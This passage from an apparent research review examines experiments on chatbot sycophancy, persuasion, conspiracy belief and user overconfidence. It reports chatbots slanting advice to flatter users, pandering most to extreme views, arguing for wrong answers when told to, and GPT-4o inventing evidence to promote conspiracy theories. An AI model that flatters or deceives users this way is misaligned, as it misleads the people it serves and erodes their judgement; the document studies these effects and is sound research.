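Here β is the amount of slant, and d is +1 for a user leaning up and −1 for one leaning down. The user subtracts the slant she expects, β̄, and then moves part of the way towards the result:

final choice = (1 − w) × initial view + w × (message − β̄ × d)

A user gives the AI's estimate a larger weight w when she is less sure of her own view and considers the AI's information more reliable. Suppose one user starts at +10 and another at −10, the AI's honest estimate is 0, and w is a quarter. If the AI slants its messages by 4 toward each user's view, it tells them +4 and −4. Users who expect this slant correct both messages to 0 and end up at +7.5 and −7.5, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 to 15.

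If the AI is more sycophantic than they expect, with a slant of 10, the messages are +10 and −10. After subtracting 4, the users end up at +9 and −9, a gap of 18. Extra sycophancy has weakened the convergence, as it did in the experiment. In general, the model gives:

change in the gap = w × [2 × (β − β̄) − initial gap]

The formula also shows that users can converge without discounting the assistant's messages for slant. Naive users, who expect no slant, take the original messages of +4 and −4 at face value and end up at +8.5 and −8.5. The gap still shrinks to 17 because each message is less extreme than the view the user already held. Choices diverge only if the slant exceeds what users expect by more than half the initial gap. The main result is therefore consistent with users correcting for flattery, but also with users never noticing it when the assistant's slant is mild.

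Conlon and Schwardmann's more specific evidence for the discounting account comes from people with little experience of AI, who may not know how much chatbots flatter. The default chatbot brought opposite-leaning people closer together by 0.26 standard deviations among the 1,029 participants who used AI at least weekly, but by only 0.10 among the 481 who used it less. This supports the account because their model predicts less convergence among naive users.

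But infrequent users may have paid less attention to the chatbot. They rated the conversations 0.43 standard deviations less useful than frequent users did. In the model, paying less attention would mean a smaller w, which also reduces convergence.

The results for the more sycophantic chatbot can help separate these explanations. If infrequent users differ from frequent users only in how much flattery they expect, the added sycophancy should reduce convergence by the same amount in both groups. If infrequent users give the chatbot less weight, the added sycophancy should reduce their convergence less. Convergence fell from 0.26 to 0.03 standard deviations among frequent users and from 0.10 to 0.03 among infrequent users. The estimates are noisy, but they fit the second explanation better.

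Rathje and colleagues found that people saw flattering chatbots as unbiased, which also counts against the idea that most users recognize the slant and correct for it. In the simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, long conversations can make users dangerously confident in false beliefs even when they update their beliefs perfectly.

### Are assistants becoming more sycophantic?

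If a chatbot is harmless when 62% of the considerations it gives are supporting, but not when 77% are, it matters where other assistants fall. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their 60 prepared opening messages, two for each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average, but 73.5% of them were less sycophantic than the experiment's default chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as its more sycophantic version. They found no significant trend among models released since 2024.

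They also tested whether the chatbot had behaved unusually well because a sentence in its instructions mentioned a research study. Removing that sentence barely changed the balance of its first replies, in which 62.0% of the considerations were supporting, compared with 64.3% when the sentence was included.

However, these were replies to mild opening messages such as "I'm leaning toward sending a substantial amount." Assistants may be more agreeable with people who have strong convictions. In *AI Pandering*, language models played users with various political outlooks and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with chatbots. The chatbots moved towards the simulated user's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of conversations, and they adapted most to users with extreme views.

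Companies might still make assistants more sycophantic if customers wanted it. After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was on a five-point scale, and chose whether to have the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. For a random 1% of participants, one of these choices determined which chatbot they got. People rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the default one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though this last difference was only marginally significant. All three differences are tiny, but they give no sign that people want more flattery than they already get.

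People may not want a less sycophantic assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, participants rated an objective persona 0.78 points lower on respect and 0.52 points lower on trust than the default assistant, on five-point scales. Cheng and colleagues also found that people trusted a flattering chatbot more than a critical one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have set sycophancy close to the level users like best.

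The average effect could also understate the harm if people used AI mainly for decisions on which it misleads them. Before each decision, participants said whether they would rather discuss it or a later one with a chatbot. They were more interested in discussing complex decisions and those with a correct answer, and less interested in discussing moral ones. The default chatbot brought people who leaned opposite ways closer together by 0.20 standard deviations, whether or not they had wanted to discuss the decision.

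### Political opinions and firmer convictions

A second large experiment compared people who discussed policy with ordinary assistants to a control group, and found no convergence in their views. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the participants discussed policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy and the regulation of chatbots, while the control group talked about travel. All participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

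After the policy conversations, the standard deviation of opinions on a proposal had risen by an average of 0.10 to 0.11 points. This increase was statistically significant on its own, but not when compared with the travel group (p = 0.07). The average gap between Democrats and Republicans rose by only 0.03 points. Ordinary assistants may spread political opinions out slightly, but the experiment doesn't establish that they do.

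A wider spread can also come from people with no opinion acquiring one, rather than from people moving further in the direction they already leaned. Hewitt and colleagues did not report people's confidence in their views, so the results don't show whether the conversations increased it.

Earlier deliberative polls had covered the same proposals. In these polls, randomly selected citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. The assistants shifted average opinion in similar directions to the polls, which suggests they passed on some of the same information. But the polls narrowed the gap between the parties by 0.31 points and the assistants did not. One difference is that citizens in a deliberative poll meet people who disagree with them.

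Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects tied to people's identity. Most of their participants had probably never thought about how to split training hours between two racehorses, so they had little to defend when the chatbot objected. In their model, someone with a firm view gives the AI's message less weight, which makes her harder both to correct and to flatter into a more extreme position. Participants also didn't choose what they discussed, and their chats lasted three minutes on average. Allan Brooks, by contrast, talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours about an idea he cared about.

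## What happens to confidence when a chatbot argues against the user?

A chatbot that disagrees can leave a user less sure of her belief, convinced of the opposite, or surer than before. The average change in confidence doesn't show which of these happened. If ten people are 80% sure of a claim and two of them switch to being 80% sure that it's false, average belief in the claim falls by 12 points. It would fall by the same amount if all ten became 68% sure.

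In the experiments with skin images and imagined patients, the AI only showed a different diagnosis or briefly explained it, and a little under half of people switched. On some quiz questions, a chatbot that argued for its answer persuaded nine in ten people to switch. Beliefs in conspiracy theories are harder to change, and most people who shift at all still believe the theory, but less firmly. None of the experiments below found a group that became surer, on average, of the belief the chatbot argued against.

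### Talking people into new answers

The largest shifts come from four experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions with two options each, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when somebody in a canoe drops a rock from the canoe into the pool. (It goes down, but only 19% of students got this right in a trial run.)

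Participants then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, the assistant built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

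In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. For the fifth conversation, the researchers chose a question the student had been least sure about. Average confidence on these questions rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. 79% of students switched to the assistant's answer. Even if everyone who kept their answer was completely certain of it, those who switched must have been about 70% confident on average.

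Jones and colleagues treat 0% on this slider as a pure guess, which would be right half the time. On that reading, a rating of 21% corresponds to about a 60% chance of being right and 76% to about 88%, so overconfidence rose from roughly 10 points to roughly 41. Regression to the mean would probably have caused some of this rise even without the assistant. But participants' average rating across all questions was only about 65%, so regression is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

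Accuracy was unlikely to improve, because the assistant argued for the right answer with only about half the students and was no more persuasive when it did. 76% of those students switched, compared with 82% of the students it argued toward a wrong answer.

The table shows how many people ended up with the assistant's answer after the fifth conversation in each experiment.

| Experiment | Question discussed last | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
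|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with feedback | One the person was least sure of | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, no feedback | One the person was least sure of | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, with feedback | The right answer the person was surest of | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, no feedback | The right answer the person was surest of | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, GPT-5, with feedback | One the person was sure of, rightly or wrongly | 90% | 55% | – |
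| 4, human adviser, with feedback | One the person was sure of, rightly or wrongly | 51% | 45% | – |

Learning the correct answers made a large difference. In the second experiment, 128 students had the same conversations but never learned the correct answers, and an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times.

The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and made it harder for the assistant to persuade them. The last question was now the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. Without feedback, 48% of students gave in to the assistant with the bad record and 38% to the one with the good record, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

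Half of these students had no conversation with the assistant and saw only a sentence naming its answer. Of this group, 17% adopted a wrong answer on the last question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. A conversational format may also increase trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was wrong.

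In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults had either GPT-5 or another participant as their adviser. In first conversations where adviser and participant disagreed, GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 50%. A good track record made GPT-5 much more persuasive but hardly helped human advisers, perhaps because they often couldn't explain an answer even when it was right. When assigned the right answer, human advisers made false statements (such as "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity") in 35% of conversations, and GPT-5 in about 5%. The human advisers were ordinary people who had just seen the questions for the first time, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-5 would compare with a physics teacher.

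### When was switching a mistake?

Many of those who switched to a wrong answer had good reason to. Suppose someone starts with no idea how accurate an adviser is and considers every level of accuracy equally likely. After four right answers out of four, she should expect the next to be right with probability 5/6, and after four wrong ones, with probability 1/6. On the last question of the first experiment, students' own answers were right about half the time, so a student who disagreed with the adviser with the perfect record should have given her own answer only a 17% chance and switched. The 95% who did so behaved sensibly, and the researchers misled half of them by changing the adviser's behaviour at the last moment.

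By the same calculation, after the adviser has given four wrong answers, its disagreement should raise a student's confidence in her own answer to 83%. But 61% of students adopted the adviser's answer. These students knew the adviser was poor, rating its reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average. They may have found its last argument convincing on its merits, but that is a weak justification for adopting its answer after four bad arguments.

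Participants in the third experiment had some reason to doubt themselves, even though they all began with a right answer and high confidence, because the questions were tricky. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A participant who knew this would have put the chance that her confident answer was right at about 55%. If an independent adviser that is right 80% of the time then disagreed, the chance would fall to about 23%. Someone whose 95% confidence was justified should have dropped only to 83% after the same disagreement and kept her answer. People who are overconfident on tricky questions should be easy to persuade, and the harm in this experiment came from an adviser that the researchers had told to deceive them.

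Without feedback, people noticed some signs that an assistant was wrong. In the second experiment, the first conversation was about a question they felt sure of. Among those who disagreed with the assistant, 88% switched to its answer when it was right and 54% when it was wrong. Afterwards, people also estimated that the always-wrong assistant had made more incorrect statements than the always-right one. Yet on the last question, they were as likely to follow the always-wrong assistant as the always-right one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep a particular answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

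### Correcting conspiracy beliefs

A chatbot can also reduce people's confidence in false beliefs by arguing against them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% of its initial level, and the drop was still there two months later. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered also fell.

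*Science* later attached a warning to the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. The researchers reported that a corrected analysis gave results in the same direction and of similar size. The corrected data, which they released in September 2026, cover 2,044 people in the main analyses and still show a drop of about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

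The original team has also repeated the experiment and looked for the cause. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), *Just the Facts*, conversations with GPT-4 lowered average belief from 80.5 to 69.6 on a scale from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). In a second study with GPT-5.2, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a drop of only 1.4 points in a control group that talked about subjects such as cats and dogs. The drops with GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were 14% and 18% of the starting level, a little less than in 2024.

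Few people changed sides. Of those who began above the midpoint of 50, 16.5% ended below it after talking to GPT-4 and 23.1% after talking to GPT-5.2, compared with 1.5% of the control group. The typical believer who became less confident still thought the theory was more likely true than false. Fact-checks in a related project found that about nine in ten theories were false. If the same is true of these theories, an average belief of 66 is still overconfident by more than 50 points.

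Most of the first study was a search for the active ingredient. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time and compared the drop with the 10.9 points that the ordinary version produced:

| Change to the conversation | Average drop in belief |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 points |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
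| Participants see the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI writes about half as much | 13.8 |
| The AI must persuade without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the ban on facts and arguments made a detectable difference, though the other changes may have had effects smaller than the six or seven points the experiment could reliably detect. In the second study, a single message written for the individual participant had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation, probably because it addressed the person's own reasons. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations that answered each person's own claim lowered confidence more than a plain statement that the claim was incorrect.

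People don't seem to be deferring to a machine, either. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that the chatbot was a human expert, and this made no significant difference to how much their beliefs weakened. *Just the Facts* pooled three experiments and found that each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with a drop in belief about two points larger, but people with low trust still lowered their belief by around 11 points.

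### Do people ever dig in?

Psychologists call it a backfire effect when evidence against a belief strengthens it. *Just the Facts* found no such effect on average among believers in conspiracy theories, even though they can treat any denial as part of the plot. Average belief fell at every starting level, including among the fifth of participants who were most convinced. It also fell among people who called the theory very important to their view of the world, among those whose friends and family shared it, and even among those who knew that the AI was trying to change their minds.

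Averages can hide individuals who moved the other way. Of the 1,058 people in the first study who explained their reaction to a fact-based version of the chat, 584 (55%) had lowered their rating and 474 (45%) had not. The 45% includes people whose rating stayed the same, so the share who became surer is probably well below that. Ratings also vary by a few points when people give them twice, so some of the increases may not be reactions to the chatbot. Those who weren't persuaded complained of shallow answers, weak evidence or bias.

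The quiz experiments had similar results. In the third experiment, some students watched an assistant be wrong four times before it argued against the right answer they were most confident in. These students had the best reason to become surer, but after a conversation their confidence still moved an average of 24 points toward the wrong answer, on a scale from certainty in one option to certainty in the other.

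### Are true claims more persuasive than false ones?

If true claims were much easier to argue for than false ones, being persuaded of a claim would be a reason to trust it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is so in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, rating it about 55 out of 100 on average, and randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

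| Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Change when it argued for the theory | False claims when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | −12.1 points | +13.6 points | 11.8% | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 4.5% | 22.8% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 | 4.0% | 5.9% |

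On average, GPT-4o was as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, and its ordinary safeguards made no real difference. One participant's confidence that the government controls behaviour with "chemtrails", the white lines behind aircraft, rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. People also saw the chatbot as less adversarial when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one, and as equally unbiased in both cases.

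Truth had some advantages. In the first of these experiments, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. False beliefs were also easy to undo. After the experiment, a second conversation corrected the false claims and lowered belief to about 6 points below where it had started. The participant who feared chemtrails ended at 10%. It isn't clear how much of this drop came from the corrections and how much from learning that the first chatbot had been deceptive.

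Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds. The remaining 4.6-point effect may come partly from false claims it still made and partly from true facts it chose because they favoured the theory. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, so the GPT-4o results show what a chatbot can do when it complies, not what current assistants normally do.

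Jones and colleagues found that AI assistants gained a larger advantage from arguing for the right answer when people were more confident to begin with. They pooled conversations from all four experiments in which the assistant's track record couldn't distort the comparison. The assistants persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 71% when arguing for the wrong one. The estimated gap grew from about 1 percentage point for people who began 50% confident to about 17 points for those who began 90% confident.

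Nearly all of this change came from people who were initially right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the estimated chance that an assistant could talk them out of their answer fell from 82% to 60%. Among people who were wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%. Confident people who are right often know something that exposes a bad argument, while those who are wrong may know little that counters a good one. When participants saw only a one-sentence hint, correct answers had no advantage, which suggests that people need to see the argument to find its flaw.

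Some of the advantage arose because GPT-4.5, which played the assistant in the first three experiments, sometimes conceded when it couldn't defend a false answer. It did so most often on a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, where it had to argue that the starter reaches half its ten-day size on day 5 instead of day 9, the correct answer. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. If newer models can defend any position without contradicting themselves, users will have fewer clues that an answer is false.

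Being persuaded by a chatbot can be weak evidence that it is right. On the last question of the fourth experiment, people adopted GPT-5's answer 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.24. By Bayes' rule, if GPT-5 is equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer, an answer it persuades someone to adopt has a 55% chance of being right. For human advisers, the rates were 65% and 33%, which makes the chance 66%, but this contrast is tentative because the difference between human and AI advisers wasn't statistically significant. In ordinary use, an assistant is usually meant to give the right answer, so being persuaded by it is better evidence, but this is due to the assistant's accuracy and not the user's ability to judge its arguments.

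### Who holds on to a correct answer?

Participants who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly, but they were no better at resisting the assistant. People with a greater need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking hard, were somewhat harder to persuade. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on this trait had a switching rate about 4 percentage points lower.

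That effect is small compared with the effect of feedback, which in the third experiment lowered the always-wrong assistant's success rate from 48% to 21%. It also doesn't show that thoughtful people have better judgement. The analysis adjusted for whether the assistant was right but didn't test whether thoughtful people resisted false arguments more than true ones, so they may just be more stubborn.

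In the 2024 conspiracy study, people who scored one standard deviation higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to revise beliefs in light of evidence, lowered their belief by an extra 3.7 points. Participants filled in the questionnaire about 12 days after the chat, so some may have described themselves as open-minded because they had changed their minds. No experiment covered here has shown that the same people both give up false beliefs and keep true ones, as good calibration would require.

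The assistant's manner may matter too. In the quiz experiments, the odds of winning the user over were 2.5 times as high when the assistant's opening message flattered the user, after controlling for what the user had written first. But in *Just the Facts*, chatbots that built more rapport didn't lower conspiracy beliefs any further. The first three quiz experiments limited the assistant to messages of about 300 characters, which left little room for evidence, while the chatbots in the conspiracy study wrote over 1,200 words per conversation. Flattery may matter more when users have less evidence to judge by, though neither project assigned it at random.

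## Do people know how well they did with an assistant's help?

People tend to overrate their results both when an AI assistant has helped them and when they work alone. To learn whether assistants make people worse judges of their own work, researchers have to compare confidence with results in both groups. In the experiments that allow this comparison, the answer depended largely on how often the assistant was right. People with a mostly right assistant were no more overconfident than people without one, but people whose assistant was nearly always wrong were far more overconfident.

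### ChatGPT on a law-school admission test

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. For each problem, participants had to send at least one message to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, then choose an answer and rate their confidence in it. At the end they guessed how many of the 20 they had solved.

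On average, people using ChatGPT solved 13.0 problems but guessed that they had solved 16.5. In an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues, 3,543 people averaged 9.5 on the same problems without AI. So ChatGPT probably raised people's scores by about 3.5 problems, and people overestimated their scores by the same amount. They would have done slightly better by copying every answer, since ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7 over 100 attempts.

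This experiment had no unaided group of its own, so Fernandes and colleagues ran another in which 245 people used ChatGPT and 207 worked alone. To encourage honest self-assessment, they promised a bonus to anyone whose guess came close to their score.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 17.1 | 13.6 |
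| Overestimation | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers (0–100) | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 83 | 73 |
| Sensitivity (0.5 is chance) | 0.62 | 0.61 |

ChatGPT users scored higher than the other group, but both groups overestimated their scores by almost exactly the same amount. This comparison therefore gives no evidence that using AI caused the overestimation, although the university's account of the research is titled *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

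The ChatGPT users were actually less overconfident than people without AI when they rated individual answers. Both groups rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain". If slider positions can be read as percentages, the ChatGPT users were about 85% confident and 67% right, an overconfidence of 18 points. People without AI were about 75% confident and 49% right, an overconfidence of 27 points.

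The groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to ChatGPT. Each began with 250 people, and the researchers excluded 43 from the unaided group but only 5 from the ChatGPT group, mostly for finishing too quickly. Removing more careless people from one group than the other could shift that group's scores and guesses.

### Did the Dunning-Kruger effect disappear?

Koch cites these law-test results as evidence that weak and strong performers differ less in self-judgment when they use AI. The Dunning-Kruger effect still appears in the raw scores from Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment, although they go further than Koch and conclude that it ceased to exist. The lowest-scoring group solved 10.8 problems and thought it had solved 15.3, while the highest-scoring group solved 16 and thought it had solved 17.7.

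Their conclusion comes from a statistical model designed to separate a general tendency to guess too high from a lack of insight into one's own skill. The model gives each person a skill, θ, and sets their chance of solving a problem at Φ(θ). Here Φ is a standard curve that turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. When people guess their score, they behave as if their chance were:

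perceived chance = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

The bias, b, raises everyone's guess. The noise, σ, describes how loosely guesses follow skill. When σ is 1, guesses rise in step with skill. When σ is larger, all guesses move closer to 50%, so weak performers guess too high and strong ones too low. Fernandes and colleagues count a pattern as a Dunning-Kruger effect only if b is above 0 and σ is above 1.

The table gives their estimates and what these imply for a person who solves a quarter of the problems and for one who solves three quarters.

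| Group | b | σ | Guess of someone who solves 25% | Guess of someone who solves 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues' participants, no AI | 0.23 | 1.78 | 40% | 69% |
| First experiment, ChatGPT | 0.45 | 1.01 | 41% | 87% |
| Second experiment, no AI | 0.75 | 1.53 | 52% | 82% |
| Second experiment, ChatGPT | 0.63 | 1.13 | 48% | 88% |

With ChatGPT, σ was close to 1, so by this measure the effect was gone or at least much smaller. In the second experiment, the plausible range for σ was 0.93 to 1.36, which allows for a modest effect. But weak performers hardly got better at judging themselves. The gap between weak and strong performers narrowed mainly because strong performers, who are fairly modest about their scores without AI, now overestimated them too.

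ChatGPT probably produced this result by doing most of the participants' work for them. In the first experiment, more than half of the participants scored 14, 15 or 16 and nobody scored higher, so they differed little in skill. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware of how well they did, which wouldn't mean that less skilled people had become better at judging their own performance.

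They also found that people who claimed to know more about how AI works overestimated their scores more. The correlation was 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second, so self-rated knowledge accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Self-rated knowledge had no detectable link with actual scores. Aalto University quotes one of the researchers, Robin Welsch, as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the study can't show that learning about AI causes overconfidence. Participants rated their own knowledge, and someone who exaggerates how well they understand AI may simply exaggerate their test score as well. Two other parts of the questionnaire, on judging AI critically and using it in practice, had weaker links with overestimation, and only one of these was statistically significant.

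### An assistant that was wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) decided in advance when their assistant would be wrong, whereas GPT-4o's mistakes on the law-school problems were unplanned. They used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions suggest a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

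In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short, confident explanation. Those with access to the chatbot consulted it on about half of the puzzles, and adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

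People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. The last two figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chat, so the effect was larger when they did open it.

Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%. Since the chatbot was right about half the time, its users' accuracy was about 51%. They therefore overestimated their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 20 for people working alone. Their confidence depended very little on how often the chatbot had given them a wrong answer. Each additional puzzle with wrong advice lowered a person's accuracy across the test by about 5.6 points on average, but lowered their confidence by only 1.1 points, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero.

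The rise in overconfidence depends on the researchers' choice of a chatbot that was wrong half the time. If the chatbot had been right about two thirds of the time, people who used it in the same way and felt just as confident would have been as overconfident as the unaided group. With an even more accurate chatbot, they would have been less overconfident. This fits the law test results, where GPT-4o was right 68% of the time and its users overestimated themselves no more than other people did.

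Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when an accountant uses a calculator. Across their three experiments with 1,372 people, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73% of the time. In another 20% of cases they rejected it and found the right answer, and in the remaining 7% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

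Counting every adopted wrong answer as surrender probably overstates how often people stopped thinking. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people without the chatbot also got more than half of the puzzles wrong. A participant might have thought about a puzzle and worked out "10 cents" herself, then asked the chatbot and got the same answer. The experiments didn't record what people believed before they opened the chat, so nobody can tell who abandoned a right answer and who found support for a wrong one. Wrong advice certainly misled some people, because it reduced accuracy well below the unaided level. People were more likely to follow wrong advice if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they scored higher on a short intelligence test.

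### Did money and feedback help?

Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested whether people would check the chatbot more carefully if they had a reason to. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. Everyone also did one puzzle, placed at random, without access to the chatbot.

| | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
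|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | 20% | 42% |
| Adopted the chatbot's answer when it was right | 88% | 92% |
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42% | 64% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot had the right answer | 69% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot had the wrong answer | 31% | 46% |

People became better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. But much of the gain in accuracy seems to have come from trying harder in general, since accuracy without the chatbot rose by 22 points. Wrong advice still made motivated people 18 or 19 points less accurate than they were alone. Everyone who earned money also received feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

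Participants in this experiment rated their confidence after each answer. Their confidence averaged 82.2% when the chatbot was available and 77.5% when it wasn't. There was no reliable difference in confidence between those who had incentives and feedback and those who didn't. Confidence was also about the same whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong. On average, participants were overconfident by about 8 points when it was right and about 45 when it was wrong. Overall, they were overconfident by 26 points with the chatbot, compared with about 25 on the puzzle without it.

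Confidence was still somewhat useful for spotting errors. For each 10-point rise in a person's confidence in an answer, the odds that the answer was right were 22% higher.

### When people stop answering "I don't know"

Someone who knows the limits of their knowledge can decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how an assistant affects people's willingness to do this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

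The researchers chose details that few people write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got the questions wrong almost every time. In most of the experiments, participants who asked for help saw one of its saved wrong answers.

In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3%. Across all the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. On at least 18 of every 100 questions, then, people with AI failed to give a right answer they would have given without it, so the assistant did more than encourage guesses on questions they would have skipped.

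Another of the experiments, with 812 people, also measured confidence and tested what happened when a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and "I don't know" cost nothing.

| | No AI, no money at stake | AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Right answers, out of all questions | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
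| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

Without AI, people's average confidence exceeded the percentage of questions they got right by about two points when no money was at stake and about five points when money was. With AI and no money at stake, people were overconfident by about 66 points, the largest gap in any of these experiments. With money at stake, the gap fell to about 56 points, mostly because people asked for advice less often (on 4.9 of six questions instead of 5.4) and got more answers right.

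Participants should answer under the payment rule only if they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. People with AI were 73.5% confident on average, so answering looked profitable to them. But they would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions by following the rule, compared with 8 cents for people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people set a lower threshold for answering when they have a fluent reply in front of them. But their results can be explained without a change in the threshold. If someone answers whenever she is more than 50% sure, and the assistant raises her confidence from 30% to 76%, she will stop saying "I don't know" even though her threshold hasn't changed. We can't tell from the published averages whether people with AI answered at confidence levels at which they would otherwise have declined, as they would with a lower threshold.

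Two further experiments left out the confidence ratings, which may have encouraged guessing, and reminded participants of the payments before each question. People who could ask for AI advice declined 8% of questions when money was at stake and 2% when it wasn't. People without AI declined 41% and 32%. When the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines, people declined 7% and 1%. Money made people somewhat more cautious, but those with AI still declined far less often than those without it.

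Ordered by how often the assistant was right, the experiments form a fairly consistent pattern:

| Experiment | Assistant right | Overconfidence without AI | Overconfidence with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school problems, second experiment | 68% | 27 points | 18 points |
| Puzzles, first experiment | About 50% | 20 points | 26 points |
| Puzzles, third experiment | About 50% | 25 points | 26 points |
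| Film details, no money at stake | Almost never | 2 points | 66 points |

People with AI reported average confidence between 76% and 85% in all four rows, although their accuracy ranged from 10% to 67%. They seem to have generally expected the assistant to be right, and adjusted that expectation very little to the task. Small differences between the rows mean little because the tasks and rating scales differ.

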